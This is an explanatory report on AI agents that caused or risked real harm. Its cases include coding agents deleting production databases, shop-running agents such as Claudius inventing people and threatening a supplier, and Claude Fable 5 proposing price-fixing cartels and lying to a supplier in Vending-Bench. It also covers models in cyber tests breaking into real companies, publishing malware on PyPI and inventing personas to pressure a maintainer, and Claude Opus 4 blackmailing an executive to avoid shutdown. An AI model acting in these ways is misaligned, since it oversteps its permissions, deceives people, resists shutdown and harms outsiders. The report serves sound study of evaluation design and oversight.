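| Knight, 2012 | A reused flag, and old code on one server | Yes, a new flag would not have started Power Peg | Only in part: the router had to trade, but a cap could have limited it |
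| CME, 2010 | Unexplained | Yes, if the live market rejected orders marked as tests | Yes, if the test system could not connect to the live market |
| Replit, 2025 | One database for development and live use | Doubtful for the agent, though it might have alerted Lemkin | Yes, once a second database existed |
| PocketOS, 2026 | A token with access to the whole account | Perhaps, if the agent had seen "production" before deleting | Yes, a token limited to web domains could not delete a volume |

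A label could have worked at Knight and CME because software would have checked it every time. The Replit agent was only given instructions to read, and it had already ignored an order to change nothing. Crane's agent also had written rules against destructive commands.

For *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small AI models everyday tasks on an invented shop's databases. On one system, Valkey, the agents had a note saying that production data was in database 0 and staging data in database 1. Every connection started in database 0. In 38 of the 72 trials where the task was to clean up or reset staging, the agent ran an erase command without first switching to database 1 and wiped the production data. After the researchers withdrew permission for the erase commands, the agents lost no original production records in any Valkey trial.

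The models in the experiment were far weaker than the leading commercial ones and struggled with Valkey even on simple tasks, so the 38 failures provide little evidence of how often a strong agent would make this mistake. The permissions result is easier to generalise, because a database rejects a forbidden command whichever model sends it.

Restricting permissions protects production data only if the restrictions block the operations that would destroy it. On PostgreSQL, a widely used database, agents destroyed original production records in 21 of 432 trials with full permissions, and in the same number with restricted ones. The restrictions stopped agents from removing whole tables but let them delete rows, which ordinary work requires. Kaya and colleagues also used a script, with no AI model involved, to run a clean-up meant for staging against production, and none of the restrictions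 they tried stopped it. The account had permission to delete rows in both places, so the database allowed the deletions.

A restriction also fails if an agent can find a stronger credential, as at PocketOS. The researchers had planted an administrator's password in the production data. Agents with restricted permissions found it in 106 trials of the main experiment and used it in 24 of them, mostly after the database had denied them a request. Outside the laboratory, 46 of 254 published code repositories for connecting AI agents to databases had credentials written into their files, according to *MAP* (2026).

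Replit's and PocketOS's data was restored from copies that the agents had not destroyed. Kaya and colleagues describe a similar recovery at DataTalks.Club in February 2026, after a coding agent deleted the production database and its automatic backups during a migration. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from an internal copy. Knight could not have recovered this way, because restoring a database does not cancel trades with other firms.

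Developers understandably leave such connections open because approving every command is slow. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off approvals on machines that also held credentials for production databases. Two of their agents deleted tables from live systems. Both tables were temporary, and the developers had recently made them and meant to rebuild them, so no production data was lost and the organisation did not record a security incident. The agents could have used the same access to delete a table that customers depended on.

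## Language models that play roles while holding real tools and money

The agents at Replit and PocketOS were doing routine programming. Developers also give language models characters to play, such as a shopkeeper or a trader, and sometimes connect the character to real goods and money.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next:

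P(next token | all the tokens so far)

Software picks one token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of human writing, so its probabilities reflect how such texts usually continue. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe two additions that turn the model into a conversational partner. Software alternates the user's text with the model's, and an opening prompt, normally hidden from the user, describes a character and gives sample dialogue. The model plays a role in the sense that the most plausible continuation is then whatever that character would write next.

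Janus, a pseudonymous writer, had put forward a similar view in the essay *Simulators* in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, explains Janus's argument that a language model is a simulator and that the characters in its text are "simulacra" that exist only while it runs. Earlier writers on AI safety had instead expected an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. A reader commenting under Janus's essay objected to the word "simulator", arguing that models predict text and probably do not simulate a world moving forward in time, but defended the distinction between a model and its characters.

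The character a model plays is not fixed in advance, and each new message can narrow or replace it. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and keeps it in mind, whereas a model produces answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. The possible characters come from the training text, which includes many stories about AI systems that attack people to protect themselves.

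### The same line in a story and in a shop

Suppose a user asks a model for a short story about a computer that runs a failing shop and pays off a blackmailer. At the climax, the model writes `transfer(to="R. Voss", amount=900)`. The user reads the line, and no money is transferred.

Suppose a developer gives the same model the role of a shopkeeper and connects it to a payment service. Someone calling himself Voss emails the shop and threatens to ruin its reputation unless it sends him $900. The model stays in character as a worried shopkeeper and writes `transfer(to="R. Voss", amount=900)`. This time the line is a working tool call, and Voss receives $900.

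The model generated the line token by token both times. A well-trained model might write it less readily in the shop, because the prompts differed. But the software that carries out the line has no information about whether the model was "in character". Similarly, a person who receives a threat through an email tool cannot see the prompt that assigned the role. Real forces would have the same problem if they received orders from a model playing a president in a war game.

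Shanahan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the distinction between an agent that acts for itself and one that only plays at doing so "starts to look a little moot" once role-play can affect the world through users or through tools such as email.

### Whether a trained assistant is more than a role player

The argument has three premises:

1. A language model continues a text in a way that suits the character the text describes.
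2. Some characters would do harm in the situation described, and a text can evoke such a character without anyone intending it.
3. The software that carries out tool calls acts on the words, whatever led the model to write them.

If all three hold, a model with real tools can do real harm by playing a role, even if it has no aims of its own.

The third premise depends on engineering, and developers can change it by having a person or another program check each call. The first premise is the most open to challenge. Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Companies train their commercial assistants further by rewarding good answers, and an assistant that refuses the same request in a story, a chat and a shop seems to have something more stable than a role. Alexander replies that this training only makes the simulator keep playing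 one character, the helpful and honest assistant, so even what the assistant writes about itself is part of the role.

Which description is right makes little difference to the shop's bank balance. The owner needs to know how reliably the persona holds over weeks of odd requests. Even a perfectly stable persona might not be enough, because honest people bluff at poker, and an honest assistant that thinks it is playing a game may likewise do things it would refuse to do in business.

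### Vending-Bench and Project Vend

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how long a model could keep a simple business going. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. Their agent ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is easy, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens. According to Steel's summary of the results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that went wrong after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and some ended in "meltdown" loops from which the agent rarely recovered.

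Anthropic and Andon Labs then opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first month, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius. The customers, goods and checkout prices were real, but Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs' staff answered in the wholesalers' place without telling Claudius.

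Claudius lost money, most sharply on a batch of metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid. Demand for the cubes had begun with one employee's joke request for tungsten. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also gave discount codes to people who asked nicely. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

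On 31 March 2025, Claudius began playing a human. It referred to a conversation with "Sarah", a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to look for other restocking services and wrote that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then invented a meeting at which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

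Claudius failed to stay in character despite its assistant training and a prompt telling it that it was "a digital agent". It did refuse orders for harmful substances throughout the month, although employees kept trying, and its developers presumably cared most about those requests. Nobody had thought to test whether it would stay in character as a digital agent. Its threat to Andon Labs had no consequences because its email tool could not reach another supplier. With a working email tool, Claudius might have hired somebody while it thought it was a man.

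Vending-Bench had predicted this kind of breakdown fairly well, though Claudius recovered and the simulated agents mostly did not. It was less useful for predicting how Claudius would lose money. The simulated job consisted of stock, orders, prices and fees, while the real one included dozens of people asking for favours over a chat program. Claudius might have lost less with less mischievous customers. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made it too willing to agree to their requests.

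Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in its December instalment, reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, after the company moved to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5), showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business expanded to machines in San Francisco, New York and London. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that Anthropic made the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one helped.

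Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline, but this probably helped very little. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. The two agents also nearly signed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law forbids, but an employee warned them. Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, and a person had to approve every purchase, so the shop achieved its improved results with a human check on spending.

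Reporters at The Wall Street Journal took over their own Claudius, an AI agent running a vending machine, and showed how much its results depend on its customers. The agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was ruined, according to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

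### Larger shops in 2026

Andon Labs has since given agents more money to spend. Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment* describes a boutique whose AI manager, Luna, received $100,000, a credit card and a three-year lease. Luna wrote the job advertisements and interviewed the candidates, but Andon Labs formally employs the staff (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Luna once failed to schedule anyone for a day's work. It also bought too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

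At a café in Stockholm, another agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Distill Intelligence puts the café's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor, but that figure doesn't show whether the café covers its costs.

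Andon Labs has made the simulation more like these shops. Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and trades for a simulated year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 gives that model's best result as $5,680 and Claude Opus 4.8's as $5,787. Both are less than a tenth of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy would make. The simulation thus predicts a business that grows but misses most of its opportunities, which is roughly how Project Vend's second phase turned out. The simulated business has no kitchen, so the simulation cannot predict what happened with the eggs.

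### Alpha Arena

Nof1, a company that studies AI in financial markets, tested language models with real money rather than in a simulation. Its paper *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues that fixed tests are no longer useful because the questions end up in training data and models answer them from memory. A trading simulation on past prices has the same weakness, since a model's training data may include accounts of a crash that can help it decide when to sell.

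In the first season of its contest, Alpha Arena, six models traded cryptocurrencies for just over a fortnight, each with $10,000 and the same prompts. The season ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
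| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* gives the OpenAI model's loss as 63 per cent, perhaps because the figure dates from a different time.

An investor who saw the models' high scores on financial exams would have expected better results. The ranking means little, because each model had only one account for two weeks. Protos found that Grok, Gemini and the OpenAI model were the most inclined to take short positions, which are bets that a price will fall. Those three finished last, but they might have finished first in a different two weeks.

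The benefit of using real money is less clear. Accounts of $10,000 are too small to move the price of a major cryptocurrency, so the models would probably have reached similar balances in shadow mode. Real trading did rule out optimistic assumptions about fees and the prices at which orders go through. It also caused real losses, although in this case the people who ran the test had chosen to risk the money.

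### Claude Fable 5 and the price-fixing test

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Each agent's prompt contains an instruction to outperform the others and a warning that only the most profitable will continue operating after a year and the rest "will be shut down". When Andon Labs set Claude Fable 5 against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in June 2026, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less.

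Those results come from five runs. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison only suggests that Fable 5 is more prone to it. The evidence that Fable 5 colludes readily under these conditions is much stronger.

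In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing in its written reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". At another point it reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

Fable 5 may have judged that nobody real would suffer and played to win, like someone bluffing at poker. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) records similar reasoning from the earlier model. That model noted that the simulation allowed competitors to message each other, and it agreed to collude and raised its main drinks prices by about 34 per cent. But this interpretation explains only part of Fable 5's behaviour, because the model refused to commit insurance fraud in a simulation even when Andon Labs pushed it to. If being in a simulation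 had been enough to make an action acceptable to the model, fraud would have been acceptable too. Andon Labs speculates instead that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what does harm, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

A model might behave better if it could tell that its customers were real, but how well models judge that is a separate problem. The test's incentives were also unusual, and some of them understate the danger. The prompt rewarded profit relative to rivals, so a cartel that raised every member's profit equally brought its members no closer to winning. Fable 5 in fact finished last in the Arena. Ordinary companies care about profit itself, which makes collusion more rewarding for them. Agreements should also break down more easily in the game, because the simulated year has a known end after which nobody can punish a cheat, while a real shop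 expects to face the same competitors next year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which agreements did break down. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, while Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

The real shops provide little evidence either way. Claudius erred in the opposite direction, giving away stock to anyone who asked, but it was an older model and had no rival machine to collude with. Andon Labs has shown that a capable model will propose a cartel if it has a price list, a profit target and its competitors' addresses, all of which a real business could easily supply.

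Collusion does not require a language model. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which two copies of a simple learning program set prices in a simulated market. By trial and error, each learned to answer a price cut with a much larger one, and this threat kept both prices high without any communication between the programs. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) cites a real case in which a federal court in New York held that Uber's customers had plausibly alleged that the company's pricing algorithm helped drivers fix fares. Regulators traditionally look for an explicit agreement, which they would have found in Fable 5's emails. With the simple programs, they would have had only the prices as evidence.

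## Cyber tests of AI models that reached real companies

Andon Labs invented the customers that Fable 5's cartels overcharged. Hacking tests also use invented victims, but during such tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies.

Before releasing a new model, AI developers test how well it can hack, partly to decide what safeguards it needs. They usually use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Testers normally switch off the filters that stop released models from carrying out attacks, to measure what the model itself can do. The isolation of the test environment is then the main protection for everyone outside it.

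### A fictional company and an open connection

Irregular, a security company, builds and runs these exercises for several AI developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from the production database of a medium-sized company. The company is fictional, and its computers are simulated machines on Irregular's network. Irregular gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses of those machines.

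Anthropic and OpenAI wrongly told their models that they had no internet access. The machines had an open connection, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until Anthropic checked its records in July. Anthropic's prompts also did not state a scope, the list of systems the model may attack. The addresses showed the model where to look, but nobody had forbidden it to look elsewhere. The fictional company's name also matched a real internet domain. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one because the domain was not widely known.

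In Anthropic's runs of this kind, the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, looked for another way in and found a real website under the company's name. It assumed that it had no internet access and that any site it could reach was therefore part of the exercise, so it attacked. Knowing about the internet connection would have given it a reason to suspect that the site belonged to somebody else. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concedes that telling Claude about the connection might have changed what it did.

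The models did not have to bypass any barrier to get online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction that the models did not "escape".

The matching name explains only one of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July. Each incident came from a different fictional scenario, and in the other two the models reached organisations unrelated to the target's name. A better name check would have prevented the first, but only closing the connection would have prevented all three.

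### What Anthropic found in its records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching its own test records. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access and found six in which Claude had broken into an organisation's systems. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents, one for each organisation affected.

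Claude Opus 4.7 carried out those four runs, which were the ones with the matching name. The model took passwords and access keys and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's real data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install packages. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which checks new packages for malware. Mythos 5 obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to enter the company's database. Before this, Mythos 5 had no indication that the company existed, so nobody could have used a list of similar names to identify this victim in advance.

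In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. The three models reacted differently to signs that a target was real, and in September Anthropic withdrew its first explanation, that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation.

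Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular gives a similar impression with its own figure of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, and rare events add up. If every run carried the same risk, then:

chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs = 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 ≈ 35 per cent

The risk varied between runs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular test. Four of the six came from one scenario, and a run in a properly sealed environment carries almost no risk. The six were so rare that spot checks would have been nearly useless. Somebody who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding one of them.

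Anthropic's own search also missed a case. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic staff found a batch of runs with internet access that the first search had not covered. One of them, from January 2026, contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside party's system, altered settings and read personal information, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026). The model had tried to abandon the exercise when it could not reach its target. By Anthropic's account, it was unable to abort, and it broke in afterwards.

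Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. OpenAI (2026) describes nearly the same sequence as in the Opus 4.7 runs. The prompt ruled out internet access, but the connection was open, and a fictional name matched a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for it. Irregular has found no effects beyond that site's own data.

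Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, cites The Information's account that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the internal environment of the company it entered. Irregular replied that the incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had already disclosed.

In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information and stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google had known about the incidents since July but confirmed them only on 18 September,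 when The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google said it had not thought public disclosure necessary because the model had done no harm and had stopped (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The four developers' reports add up to about nine victims. The true number is probably lower, because Irregular says models from several of its customers attacked the same domain.

### The UK institute's deliberate internet access

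The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had a similar incident in late July, but it had given the agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed to download tools and that a capable human attacker would also have internet access.

The agents worked in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attack and defence. AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one and ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, out of 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

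The evidence that Mythos 5 is the more reckless model is weaker than it appears from the count, because the runs were not independent. If they had all been independent and the two models equally prone to such actions, a gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in fifty. But one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. The ten runs therefore contain fewer than ten separate decisions to leave the range.

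In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. It also sent harmful messages and files to real people. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no lasting harm but acknowledges that in several cases it was narrowly avoided, and only because people were alert.

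AISI's explanation partly resembles Anthropic's. In a number of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to think that no solution existed within the permitted systems. Similarly, Claude had been unable to reach some of Irregular's simulated targets. An agent has more reason to look outside the permitted systems when its intended route is blocked or seems to be. This cannot be the whole cause, since some agents at AISI left the range even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

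The UK case also bears on Anthropic's suggestion that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet in Irregular's tests. OpenAI reports that AISI's prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but agents attacked outsiders anyway. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, one of which is that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. The partial statement of scope did not contain Mythos 5, though a fuller one might have worked better.

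Willison, a software developer who has followed the incidents closely, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. Since the filters were off too, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. AISI had isolated them only from its own other systems. Anthropic likewise ran its tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive data. Both organisations had protected themselves from the models much better than they had protected outsiders. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

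### Who noticed, and when

| Model and tester | When it happened | Who noticed | Delay | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6, Irregular's environment | January 2026 | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | About seven months | Administrator access, altered settings, exposed personal information |
| Opus 4.7, Irregular's environment | April 2026 or later | Anthropic's July review | Up to about three months | Stolen credentials and user data, deleted records |
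| Mythos 5, Irregular's environment | April 2026 or later | Anthropic's July review | Up to about three months | Malicious software on 15 systems, access to a security company's database |
| Anthropic's research model, Irregular's environment | April 2026 or later | Anthropic's July review | Up to about three months | Access to one company's application |
| OpenAI model, Irregular's environment | Undisclosed | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | Unknown | Access to one website and use of its credentials |
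| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, Irregular's environment | Undisclosed | Irregular, which told its customers in late July | Unknown | Reported changes inside one company's systems |
| Gemini, Irregular's environment | May 2026 | Irregular, which told its customers in late July | About two months | Access to three companies' systems, reportedly no data taken |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | AISI's security team | Three days at most | No lasting harm found |

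AISI was by far the fastest to respond, though partly by luck. Its general security monitoring raised an alarm because an agent was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within about an hour. It had no dedicated monitoring of the test itself, so an agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

Anthropic found the incidents in Irregular's environment after OpenAI's unrelated breach at Hugging Face prompted it to look. Its discovery seems to have led Irregular to check its other customers' runs. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, but outsiders did notice the malicious package. Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic security systems with removing it, while the headline of a Der Standard newspaper article, which the article's author links to in *Edition 14* (Hakan,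 2026), credits a man from Vienna.

There was plenty of time to intervene. Claude worked for between 10 and 34 hours in each of the seven runs, whereas Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes. Irregular says that real attacks are hard to spot in the records of a hacking test, where almost everything looks like an attack, and that the models usually turned to outside targets late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. This fairly explains why the attacks would be hard to catch with an ordinary alarm system. But the attacks on real companies went to different destinations from the intended ones, and Anthropic accepts that a closer review of the network records could have exposed them.

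### The dispute over Irregular's account

Irregular blames "human oversight" for the matching name and says it has fixed the problems. It also defends internet access in general as "at times critical for realistic evaluations". Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what they could do with a model, and a developer might then release the model with too few safeguards.

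This is a good argument for AISI's choice, but it does little to justify Irregular's setup. Irregular told The Wall Street Journal that Gemini was not supposed to be able to get online, and Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that they could not get online. An internet connection that nobody knows about adds no useful realism to such a test, because people will interpret the results as those of an isolated model.

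The connection may not have been an accident. A source told Sabin that these tests were "typically internet-enabled" and that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on how to run them. Anthropic describes what went wrong as both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding". Checking the settings would catch a technician's mistake next time, but if the two companies had different ideas of the right setting, each could check its own work, find nothing wrong and still run the test with a false prompt.

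CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* points out that Irregular's post is unsigned and gives few details of the repairs. The post also does not explain how the connection came to be open or say how many outside organisations the models reached. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic found an open connection in several. Irregular says it has no evidence of a breach at any customer, but its customers are the AI developers, so this assurance does not cover the victims, which were other companies.

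Security specialists disagree about how much blame Irregular deserves. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes cutting off the internet during such tests as "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests AI models, is more sympathetic and suspects that even testers who follow every best practice will need new ones. Mittelsteadt has the better case on these incidents, because isolating a computer from the internet is an old technique and would have prevented all of them. Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely, according to Semafor's source. Fredrikson's point applies more to AISI, which wanted its agents online and had to decide what they could do there.

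The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the Anthropic incidents as a fault in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. Irregular similarly argues that the domain was so poorly protected that most leading models could have exploited it, so the incident shows nothing notable about any one of them. The shared supplier explains why competitors' models made such similar mistakes within a few months, but not the UK case, in which Irregular had no part and Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in about a fifth of its runs. The ease of the break-in also does not explain why a model attempted it. Anthropic now attributes the attempts partly to recklessness in its models.

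## How AI models judge whether a situation is real

A model's judgement can protect a real company even after somebody has left a connection open, but only if the model recognises that the company is real and then leaves it alone. Experiments that followed the 2026 incidents tested both steps, and Mythos 5 did badly on each.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Earlier work had linked a model's stated view of its situation to large differences in behaviour. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In one version, the researchers asked it to consider first whether this was a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation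 was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was in a test.

The researchers sorted the runs by what the model had concluded but did not control that conclusion, so the figures do not prove that the belief caused the blackmail. Taking the threat of shutdown seriously might have led the model to both. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a model can look safer than it is when it recognises a safety test.

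In hacking exercises, models do more harm when they say their surroundings are fake. A model that suspects a blackmail scenario is artificial may conclude that somebody is testing its character and behave well, but a model that thinks a hacking target is artificial may conclude that it is free to attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the UK institute's study of its own incident, calls the suspicion of an artificial environment "simulation awareness" and the suspicion of a test of good behaviour "evaluation awareness".

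### Anthropic's change of mind

In July 2026 Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The models had been misinformed about the internet connection, and the company thought they had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured by how its research model, the newest of the three, had stopped.

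This explanation rested mainly on what the models had written in their reasoning. In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. After further experiments, it now describes two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to finish the task even when this could do harm. The open connection remains the immediate cause of the incidents, but Anthropic no longer treats it as the main explanation for what the models did once they were online.

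### The evidence Mythos 5 explained away

Early in the run in which it attacked PyPI, Mythos 5 nearly recognised that it was on the real internet. At its 81st action, it wrote that the site's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that publishing its package on the real PyPI would be a genuine attack and "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was probably simulated. It did not recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, and it thought the date, 2026, showed that the environment was staged. Any model could make this mistake about the date, because its training data end before its release, which makes the current date look like a future one.

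The model then spent more than 1,300 actions getting the package published. At one point it was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email address, which it needed for a PyPI account. Few exercises would require these steps. Anthropic considers it negligent that the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

To see whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had treated about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet and 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and had not addressed whether the rest were real.

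The gap between 1 and 79 per cent probably overstates the bias. The prompt ruled out internet access, which gave the model in the run a fair reason for doubt, but the fresh copies had not read that prompt. They also had to answer a question that the model in the run could ignore.

Another of Anthropic's experiments avoids both problems. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the malicious package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 per cent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by the 250th action and was near zero by the time the model published the package. Signs that the internet was real had been accumulating throughout, so a fair reading of them should have made the model acknowledge the possibility more often.

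Its answers also changed for reasons that had nothing to do with the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27 per cent when the researchers called the question a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent.

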